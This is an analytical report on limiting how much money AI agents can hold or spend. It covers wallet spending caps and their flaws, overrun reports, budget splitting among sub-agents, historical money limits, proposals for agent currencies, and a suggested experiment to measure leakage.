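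| Scenario | Requests | Blocked without policy | Blocked with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Overspending | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Reused payment tokens | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Forged payment tokens | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Token used before it expires | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Same payment sent twice | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 130 | 40 | 70 |

The policy blocked only 30 of the 70 rejected requests, all because the agent had already spent its $100 for the day. The other 40 were attacks that the token checks stopped. The limit per request never blocked a request, because every request cost exactly $10.

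In the table's first two rows, the agent made more requests per run in the "normal" scenario (20, worth $200) than in the "overspending" scenario (15, worth $150). The budget therefore blocked half of normal use and a third of the overspending. A daily cap can't distinguish useful requests from wasteful ones, and the experiment doesn't measure what the agent lost by not getting the data.

Uddin and colleagues report that the policy cut total spending by 27.3%, from $550 to $400. The $150 saving matches 15 blocked requests, so the spending totals seem to cover one run, while the counts of blocked requests cover both runs. The $400 total is above $100 because the researchers cleared the records between scenarios. The percentage depends on how far they let the agents overspend. If the normal agent had made 30 requests instead of 20, the same cap would have cut spending by 38%.

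They also say that 52.8% of legitimate requests succeeded with the policy on. That figure is the plain average of the success rates in the six scenarios, including two attacks in which every request should fail. Without the attacks, 60 of 90 requests succeeded, or two thirds. The experiment does show that the cap held at $100 in every scenario, with a modest slowdown. A paid request in normal use took about 87 milliseconds, compared with 8 for one with no payment step.

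### Overruns in practice

An agent can also cost its owner money without buying anything, because the company that runs the model charges for every call. For *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) searched the public issue trackers of 21 software projects for agents, collected 110 reports from 2023 to April 2026, and classed 63 of them as confirmed overruns. The other 47 are mostly feature requests and cases where maintainers admitted that their project had no proper budget control.

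Khan groups all 110 reports by cause, not just the confirmed overruns:

- Retry loops account for 27. An agent repeats a failing call and pays each time.
- In 22, users couldn't see properly what they were spending.
- In 13, the text that the agent sent to the model kept growing, which made each call dearer than the last.
- In 12, the software had no working budget control.
- In 11, an agent passed work to sub-agents whose combined spending escaped the limit.

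The remaining 25 fall into three other groups, one of which concerns images. In one report, a single image produced 31 times as much text as the model could accept. These counts are rough, because a second person who independently sorted the reports agreed only moderately with Khan about their causes.

The largest loss in the catalogue was about $2,150, which one user ran up unintentionally. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, because of a loop in how the tool shortened long conversations. Many reports give no amount. Khan chose projects partly because their users had complained about costs, so he doesn't claim to know how common overruns are.

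A cap on purchases would not have prevented most of these losses, because the model company bills the owner's account, not the agent's wallet. Prepaid credit, which usually expires after a year, limits the bill unless the owner has turned on automatic top-ups.

Some developers limit the number of steps an agent may take, hoping to limit its costs. Khan tested three such limits with a spending cap of about half a US cent, and the overshoot reached 1,395% of the cap on an Anthropic model that wrote long answers. Software that added up the cost after each call did better but still let through one call too many. To avoid exceeding the cap, the software has to estimate the cost of each call beforehand and set that amount aside.

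Setting aside the cost of a purchase in advance is simple for concert tickets, which have a known price, but harder for a model call, whose cost depends on how much the model writes. Khan's default method sets aside four to six times the real cost and returns the difference afterwards. An agent close to its limit may therefore have to stop even though it could afford the next call. The method also fails for models that do a lot of hidden reasoning, because the usual limit on answer length doesn't cover that reasoning.

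### Splitting a budget among sub-agents

Suppose an agent has $100 and gives work to three sub-agents. If each sub-agent may spend up to the main agent's limit, together they can spend $300. With budget splitting, the main agent deducts whatever it hands over from its own limit. After giving $30 to each sub-agent it has $10 left, and the four agents together can still spend only $100. The digital euro's proposed register would similarly keep a person's several wallets within one overall limit. Budget splitting is less flexible, since one sub-agent may run out while another has $20 that it doesn't need.

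AESP reserves a sub-agent's limits out of the parent's remaining budget and also charges each of the sub-agent's payments to the parent. The chain can be up to five agents deep, and total spending never exceeds the first agent's limit. AP2's current version doesn't cover agents that pass a mandate on to other agents.

Concordat splits budgets for model usage, tool calls and dollars in the same way. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so if a main agent with $100 gave a sub-agent −$50, the software subtracted −50 from 100 and left the main agent with $150. The sub-agent's allowance was useless, but the main agent could spend $50 more than its owner had allowed. Version 0.0.3 also let an agent keep running after its dollar budget had run out. Sikaroudi fixed both faults in version 0.0.4, which accepts only finite amounts of zero or more.

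Agents that share a budget can also overspend by acting at the same moment. If $10 is left and two agents each want to spend $8, both may read the balance before either payment reduces it. Both payments then pass, totaling $16. Khan reproduced this with sub-agents in Python, and they exceeded the limit in all 30 trials. When the program let only one agent at a time check and reduce the balance, they exceeded it in none of 30 trials.

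Khan's own solution is written in Rust, a language whose compiler can reject a program that uses the same budget twice. The cap itself is still ordinary arithmetic, and for a single agent, a four-line Python counter held the limit just as well. The Rust version therefore mainly protects developers who forget to make the agents take turns.

AESP checks the budget and reserves the money in one step, so the second of two simultaneous requests can draw only on what the first has left. It releases the reservation if the signing fails. Once it has issued a signature, it keeps counting the payment as spent, because the agent could still send the signed payment.

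In AESP, an owner can give one agent several permissions, and the software approves a payment if any one of them allows it. Suppose one permission lets the agent pay a certain supplier up to $100 at a time, and a later one lets it pay anyone up to $500. The agent can now pay that supplier up to $500. For the same reason, an owner can't tighten an existing permission by adding a stricter one.

AESP keeps a separate spending total for each currency and doesn't convert between them, so an agent with a daily limit of $500 in each of two dollar stablecoins can spend $1,000 a day. An owner who wants a combined limit of $500 has to divide it between the two coins in advance.

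## What the cases show about capping value in AI agent economies

Agent wallets limit what goes out but not the balance. In the other eight cases, governments and companies tried to limit the size of the balance, how long it lasted or how it could leave.

| Case | What the rules limited | Way out or round | Cost in usefulness | Later loosened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Pesa | Balance per wallet, payments per day | Banks, cash and savings funds, all permitted | Large payments didn't fit, and traders' wallets could fill up | Yes, the cap rose tenfold |
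| Digital euro (planned) | Balance per person | Automatic transfer to the holder's bank | A hard ceiling offline and for people without a bank | Not yet issued |
| Scrip of the 1930s | Idle notes, through stamps | Redemption at the bank, early tax payments | Stamps to buy, and wholesalers took few notes | No, it ended altogether |
| Modern decaying currencies | Idle balances, sometimes redemption | Redemption, sale on exchanges, higher shop prices | Few places to spend | Partly, as the Sterntaler cut its charge |
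| Negative interest rates | Bank reserves above an exemption | Banknotes in vaults | Lower bank profits | Yes, through larger exemptions and then an end to the charge |
| Gift cards, points and AI credit | Life of the credit | Resale at a discount, buying for other people | Forgotten balances | Sometimes, as at Air Miles |
| RuneScape | Value passed between players | Junk trades, sale of whole accounts | No valuable gifts or big bets | Yes, after three years |
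| EU carbon allowances, 2005–2007 | Saving for the next phase | Credits from projects abroad | No reason to make cheap cuts in late 2007 | Yes, from the next phase |
| Agent wallets | Spending | Sub-agents, second currencies, overlapping permissions | Half of normal requests blocked in APEX | Too early to say |

Operators loosened these limits more because the limits made their systems less useful than because value leaked around them. Kenya's central bank raised its cap during the pandemic because a low one would have sent people back to banknotes. The Swiss National Bank widened its exemption after bankers complained, and Air Miles dropped its expiry deadline after members complained. Jagex removed a trade limit that it considered a great success against gold sellers, because players wanted to give things away again.

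The limits that reduced leakage mostly worked by making one particular way of moving value out unprofitable. RuneScape's trade limit made farmed gold slow to deliver, and the Swiss cash rule cancelled the savings a bank would have made by hoarding notes. Neither rule made money inside the system less attractive to hold, and the EU's reserve even makes existing allowances more attractive. Providing a permitted way out also works, as it does for M-Pesa customers who move spare money to a bank or a fund.

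Charges and deadlines on the balance itself drove value out. The best evidence comes from German banks, which held cash in their vaults to avoid the ECB's charge and quickly began to empty them once it ended. But people don't always take value out of the economy. French households with an expiring card spent more than those with no deadline, and did so in ordinary shops, while people in Wörgl used their notes to pay taxes at the town hall. A charge pushes people towards the nearest worthwhile use of their money, which in an economy with few sellers may well be moving it out.

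How holders react to a charge also depends on how easily they can move their money. German banks put little of theirs into vaults during eight years of negative rates because cash is inconvenient. When foreign banks faced a much smaller charge, they moved billions of francs electronically in only a week. An AI agent would also leave by electronic transfer, so the German banks' slow move into banknotes is a poor guide to how agents would react.

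### Proposals for agent money

Tomašev and colleagues suggest a separate agent currency with supervised exchange. They also describe auctions in which every user's agent gets the same amount of this currency to bid for computing power, datasets and priority slots. The operator would release and refresh these credits from time to time so that spending could follow people's changing priorities.

The proposal doesn't specify whether a refresh cancels unspent credits. If they carry over, an agent that sits out nine rounds can bid ten times as much as a newcomer in the tenth, which defeats the purpose of equal grants. If the refresh cancels them, credits expire every round and agents can't save.

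For local agent markets, Tomašev and colleagues draw on community currencies and cite other researchers' design principles. These include fast circulation, to prevent hoarding, and either no exchange into other money or exchange only up to a low limit, which would be a flow limit at the boundary. Tomašev and colleagues also note that no single actor controls how permeable a sandbox is. No single actor controls the effect of a balance cap either, because a cap in one market achieves little if agents can move to an uncapped one.

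A short search found no published experiment in which the money AI agents spend is capped, expires or decays, though it may have missed some. Several proposals come close. In *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?*, Chaffer (2025) suggests identity tokens that an agent would lock up as a deposit before risky work. A cap would limit how many tokens one entity could use in governance, and tokens would lose voting weight if their holder stopped contributing. The cap and the decay apply to influence rather than spending money, and Chaffer calls the framework "purely theoretical".

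Lin and Lin (2026), in *RSDM*, propose a decaying currency for AI agents. It is a certificate for metal coins in a warehouse, and the weight recorded on it would shrink over time to pay for storage. The decay isn't meant to keep balances small, since the proposal aims to give agents a sound long-term store of value. *ClawCoin* similarly aims to keep the amount of computation a balance can buy stable.

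*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes, as future work, a simulation that would follow an agent currency from minting through taxation and redistribution to destruction. *Proof of Return*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, isn't aimed at AI agents, but it combines a cap of 1,000 stablecoin dollars with decay of about 3.2% a day, which would halve an idle balance in three weeks.

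### The case for a small pot

Suppose a thousand agents each earn 10 a month and spend nothing. After 40 months they hold 400,000 in total, or 120,000 if each balance is capped at 120. A theft or software fault that emptied every wallet would do less than a third as much damage under the cap, and the gap would widen every month. Designers can rely on this benefit without knowing how agents behave.

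The cap also seems to make an escape route less worth building. Suppose the route costs 20,000 to build, every agent can then use it, and each unit moved out gains 0.05, as in the earlier model. Moving 400,000 units earns 20,000, just enough to pay for the route, but moving 120,000 earns only 6,000.

This second argument fails if the rules destroy income above the cap. Once all the wallets are full, the agents lose 10,000 units a month, and they gain 1.05 for each of those units they move out instead. The route then earns them 10,500 a month and pays for itself in two months, whereas without a cap it would earn only 500 a month on new income. A cap therefore discourages the route only if agents keep the excess somewhere legitimate, or if the operator stops paying agents whose wallets are full, which leaves those agents no reason to keep working.

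Economic theory offers another reason to keep the total amount of money small. *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (2012) studies groups whose members pay one another a dollar of artificial money for small jobs. In equilibrium, each member volunteers for work only while holding less than some threshold. If there is too little money, many members can't pay for anything. Adding money helps up to a critical amount, beyond which nobody volunteers and the system collapses. For example, if 100 members all stop working once they hold 5 dollars, trade is impossible when they hold 500 dollars in total. A limit on the total could prevent that, although a charge on balances might also lower the threshold, because members have less reason to work for money that shrinks.

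*How to Count AIs* (2026) describes control over resources as a source of leverage over agents. An AI agent needs computing power to run, and with more of it, the agent can run more copies, reason for longer and remember more. Whoever controls the supply therefore has some control over what the agent can achieve. If a limit is meant to provide this control, the operator should set it in units of computation, because a wallet capped at $120 could fund twice as much work if the price of computation halved.

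The first objection to caps is that one owner can hold many accounts. Tomašev and colleagues describe a kind of digital identity for disposable agents that anyone can derive from a cryptographic key, without registration. With such identities, an owner could create a thousand agents for almost nothing and hold a thousand times the cap. *How to Count AIs* considers it harder to tell one agent from another than to tie an agent to an accountable human. A cap per owner needs only the latter, so it is more practical than a cap per agent.

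### What agents have done with money so far

Most M-Pesa customers held so little that the cap never affected them. Language-model agents may behave differently. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) simulated part of Pokhara, a city in Nepal, with 100 agents that worked shifts, ran businesses and set prices. In some runs, 20 agents chosen at random received 5,000 rupees each. Thirteen simulated days later, they still held 96.7% of the money. Two estimates put their extra spending at 3% to 4% of the grant, compared with 20% to 50% for human households. Neither estimate for the agents was distinguishable from zero.

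Such agents would reach a cap quickly. But the town had no exit, and the only purchase that Regmi and colleagues list among the agents' actions is food, so agents had few ways to use a windfall. The agents were also passive, changing a price only about 18 times in 28,000 actions. Agents that rarely change their own prices might also ignore a 1% monthly charge, which would then shrink their balances without encouraging them to spend or leave.

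Money also built up in businesses, where a cap on owners' wallets would not have limited it. Between the quietest and busiest settings, the rate of tourist arrivals rose twelvefold and business revenue rose 4.6-fold, but wages rose only 3%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. To limit an owner's wealth, an operator would have to count the money held in the owner's businesses as well as in the owner's wallet, or set a limit of zero for businesses, as the digital euro's designers may do.

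*AI Agent Economics* describes much poorer agents, for whom a cap would rarely have mattered. It follows 24 worlds of six agents each for up to 25 days. Every agent starts with 38 units of energy, pays 3 a day to stay in the world and competes for three paid tasks a day. In the 12 worlds of the main comparison, agents earned 944 units altogether, while the daily charges came to more than 2,300. Agents made 86 transfers to each other, averaging 1.6 units, and 32 of these lifted a nearly bankrupt agent above the next day's charge.

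The daily charge there is flat, taking 60% of a balance of 5 but 6% of a balance of 50, so these worlds can't show how agents respond to demurrage. In four of them, agents could still see and transfer energy, but running out no longer had consequences. Agents made 1 transfer, compared with 41 in the matched worlds, but they made 36 promises of access to tasks and contested 89 elections for the job of handing tasks out.

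The breakdown by model doesn't support the conclusion that agents moved from holding money to holding power over work. The two worlds that ran on GPT models accounted for 39 of the 40 lost transfers, while the whole increase in promises came from the two worlds that ran on DeepSeek models, so neither family clearly replaced transfers with promises. Promises would also have been a poor way to store value, since only 9 of the 36 led to the promised task.

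Imas and Krishnan tested whether agents need money at all, in an experiment described in Imas's newsletter. Each agent started with one good, wanted another and could take one action per round. Barter worked between two agents, but with 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half of the trades succeeded. Adding a central planner helped slightly. Letting agents issue IOUs didn't help much either, and the IOUs never circulated as money, although the models could explain why that would make sense. On an exchange with money, every trade succeeded.

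This result suggests that a limit might hold better against agents than against people, because agents that can't turn an IOU into money may be slow to invent a substitute for a capped currency. But a limit so harsh that agents avoid the currency would push them back towards barter, which failed with a dozen traders. Agents in the experiment also had nothing to save for. If their wallets lost value every month, they would have a stronger reason to hold one another's IOUs.

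### Debts, compute, data and reputation

Debts are the easiest substitute to create. If an agent leaves 100 units idle for a year under demurrage of 1% a month, it has 88.6 left. If it lends them without interest to an agent that repays 100, it is 11.4 better off, and the borrower has had free use of the money. Gesell wanted demurrage to encourage this kind of lending. But the debt appears in nobody's wallet, so the operator may see small balances and think the limit works while some agents are owed many times the cap. Agents made 20 loans across the 24 worlds without being instructed to lend. The study counted a loan only if money came back within a day, so it offers no evidence of saving through debt.

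Computing power is the most useful thing an AI agent can own, but it loses value by itself. Lin and Lin reject it as a basis for money because new hardware keeps lowering the value of old hardware. Prepaid credit from model companies also usually expires after a year. An agent that buys computing power to avoid a 1% charge may therefore lose more than 1% a month unless it uses that power.

Data and memory last longer. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, expects agents' stored memory to become a kind of capital whose returns compound. An agent could spend its whole income on datasets and on notes about its customers, which would keep its balance far below the cap. The operator couldn't deduct 1% a month from that knowledge as it could from a balance. Memory is harder to sell than currency, though, so it is more useful to an agent that wants to earn more later than to one that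 wants to take value out.

Reputation can also build on itself. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, agents with a good reputation attract more work, which improves their reputation further, regardless of the quality of that work. Chaffer's decaying tokens would counteract this, but they would also penalise an honest agent that had little work for a month.

Agents can also hold other currencies. Lin and Lin describe the usual strategy in AI markets as saving in Bitcoin and paying in stablecoins. Gitcoin, an organisation that funds open-source software, says one drawback of demurrage is that people move to alternatives that don't decay. If owners already save in one currency and pay in another, a charge on the payment currency gives them a reason to hold even less of it.

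When an agent buys data from another agent in the same market, no value leaves the market, and both may benefit. But assets that substitute for credits do more to weaken the argument that caps prevent runaway wealth, because an agent's power would come from its hardware, data and reputation.

### Saving for one large job

An agent may have good reasons to build up a balance. For example, it might need 400 for a single job, such as a long run on an expensive model or a licence for a dataset. The table shows how many months it must save, assuming it spends nothing in the meantime and adds its income after each month's charge.

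| Rule | Earns 10 a month | Earns 40 a month |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 40 | 10 |
| Decay of 1% a month | 51 | 11 |
| Decay of 2% a month | 80 | 12 |
| Expiry after 12 months | Never | 10 |
| Cap of 120 | Never | Never |

With 1% monthly decay, the small earner takes 51 months to reach 400, earning 510 and losing about 109 of it. At 2.5% or more, its balance would level off before reaching 400, as it does under 12-month expiry.

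Demurrage and expiry mostly affect agents that earn little and barely affect larger earners, while a balance cap limits both groups. This should concern designers who worry about rich agents, because demurrage is the rule people usually recommend against hoarding.

The agent that saves for years also has the strongest reason to leave. At 1% a month, it passes the exit threshold in its 13th month, long before it can afford the job. If the job is also sold outside, the agent may save there instead.

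Spending limits can rule out large jobs too. *Agent Token Exchange* (2025), a small personal project with six simulated agents, limited each agent to spending 500 tokens at once, so it refused a 660-token call to an expensive model. The agents' total balance still grew from 60,000 to about 73,900 in one simulated day, because they earned three times as much as they spent. One toy simulation is weak evidence, but it gives an example of balances building up under a spending limit.

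One possible answer is to use decaying money for running costs and durable money for savings. *Universal Basic Income with Time-Decaying Currency* (Yamada, 2026) simulated this for households, using simple rules and no language models. Each household received the decaying currency as a basic income, earned wages and saved in the ordinary currency, and could not convert one into the other.

The outcome depended less on the size of the payment than on the share of household necessities that the decaying currency could buy. People kept doing essential work until that share passed a certain level, and then the supply of that work dropped abruptly. The average share of people not working also rose as shops accepted the currency for more things, even where nobody went without necessities. Yamada interprets this as a delay in building skills, although the model measures only who works.

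A decaying allowance that covers all of the agents' running costs might leave some of them idle. Leakage would also shift to the durable currency, since that is the one worth taking out of the economy.

### Pools, loans, escrow and higher tiers

Four agents that each pay 10 credits a month into a shared account have 400 after ten months, before any of the credits are a year old, so pooling gets round a 12-month expiry. If they take turns spending the pool, each gets a job worth 400 every 40 months, as often as an agent saving alone with no limit. But the agent that goes first has paid in only 100 when it gets its job, so the others have lent it 300, which it owes in future payments.

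The operator also has to decide whose limit the shared 400 counts towards. If the pool has its own, larger limit, one owner can register four agents and use the pool to hold more than the owner's limit allows. Counting each member's share towards its owner's limit prevents this, as long as the operator knows who owns each agent.

With a loan from the seller, the agent gets the job at once and pays 10 a month for 40 months. This works under every limit in the table, because the buyer never has to hold more than 10. The seller risks the agent running out of money or being switched off by its owner, so it will probably charge interest or require a guarantee from the owner. Sellers then hold claims worth hundreds of units, which they could sell for ordinary money outside the market. A limit on withdrawals would not affect these sales, because the inside money would never pass through the operator's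 gateway.

Escrow keeps savings with a third party that releases them only for a named job. If the operator exempts escrow from the limit, the small earner can again save enough in 40 months. But an agent could also name a job it has no plans for, leave the money in escrow for years and then cancel. The operator can remove this advantage by refunding only what the agent would have had in its wallet. An escrow of 240 built up over 24 months would return 214 on cancellation under 1% monthly decay, or 120 under 12-month expiry. Agents would then have nothing to gain from naming false jobs, though honest savers would also lose value if their job fell through.

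This refund rule doesn't stop an agent from naming a friendly seller that takes the 400, does no work and passes most of it back. To prevent this, the operator would have to approve sellers or check that they had done the job. Escrow also lets a large pool of value build up again. If all thousand agents save for a job at this price, escrow could hold up to 400,000, over three times what their capped wallets can hold, and a single breach could expose it all.

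Higher limits for verified agents resemble the tiers for Indian wallets and OpenAI's prepaid credit. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* warns against basing such permissions on capability tests, which measure what an agent can do under ideal conditions, not whether it understands the limits on what it should do. Such tests would also give the highest limits to the agents most likely to outgrow the rest.

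Even when tests for higher limits work well, agents that pass can sell the use of their limits. An agent with a limit of 1,200 can charge ten agents with low limits to hold 100 units for each of them, and an owner can rent out or sell a verified account. RuneScape players who paid for membership once kept their higher limit permanently, so gold farmers could get it cheaply. An operator could retest agents regularly and count money held for others towards the holder's limit. Chaffer raises the idea of penalties that rise steeply with the size of the holding, so that an agent in a high tier would have more to lose by cheating.

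None of the four remedies lets agents save again without reopening a way around the limit. Escrow with a wallet-value refund seems the best, because the operator can see the money, knows its purpose and can check the seller. It suits large purchases that agents can name in advance, but an agent that wants a reserve against a bad month would still need a limit high enough to cover several months of running costs.

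### An experiment to measure leakage and output

The experiment that nobody seems to have published would need a closed market like Regmi and colleagues' town, plus an exit that the researchers can watch. A scripted buyer could offer outside money for inside money at a 5% discount, after the agent had paid 20 units to set up the route. Agents could tell one another how to do it. The researchers would run separate worlds under six rules:

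- no limit
- a cap of 120, with the excess destroyed
- a cap of 120, with the excess moved to a supervised account outside
- expiry after 12 months
- decay of 8.3% a month
- no limit on wallets, but lower pay for everyone when the average balance exceeds 120

The two caps, expiry and decay all have a ceiling of 120 for an agent earning 10 a month, so any differences in the results would come from the kind of limit, not its severity. Jobs for sale would cost either 60 or 400, and agents could lend and pool under every rule.

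Leakage would be the value sold to the scripted buyer as a share of all income. The researchers would count the supervised account separately, because the rules permit it. They could measure output with tasks that a program can check, as *AI Agent Economics* does. They would also record how many large jobs agents completed, what agents owed one another, what computing power and data they held, and how many accounts each owner opened. Without these figures, a rule that merely turned balances into debts would look like a success.

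Regmi and colleagues offer a good example of strict bookkeeping. They required the change in each agent's wallet and bank balance to equal the sum of its recorded transactions, and this held in all 91 runs. Any mismatch would have meant that money was moving by a route the researchers hadn't foreseen.

All agents in a world should face the same rule, because if only some had a limit, the others would probably hold value for them. Researchers could still give randomly chosen agents in each world an unexpected grant and track how much of it they spent, kept, lent or withdrew. *AI Agent Economics* had only three worlds for each combination of model and rule in its main comparison, and ten would allow firmer conclusions.

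The researchers should remove the limits two thirds of the way through the study. If agents keep selling to the outside buyer afterwards, the limits led them to build a sales route that they would not otherwise have built.

If each month in the rules were scaled to five of the town's hourly steps, a standard run of 336 steps would cover 67 months. Running ten worlds for each of six rules on each of two models would make 120 runs. If the agents used tokens at the same rate as those in Regmi and colleagues' study, these runs would use about 21 billion tokens, roughly as many as that whole study. A few runs should last much longer, because the town's ranking of rich and poor agents looked almost fixed after two simulated weeks but had loosened considerably after 26 weeks.

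Tomašev and colleagues recommend supervised pilots on real tasks, such as running a university campus's energy grid. A simulation would be a cheap first step, but its results would soon go out of date. In the town, replacing the language model changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured, while deleting the agents' memories had no detectable effect on any of them. An operator would have to repeat at least a short version of the test whenever the agents in its market moved to a new model.
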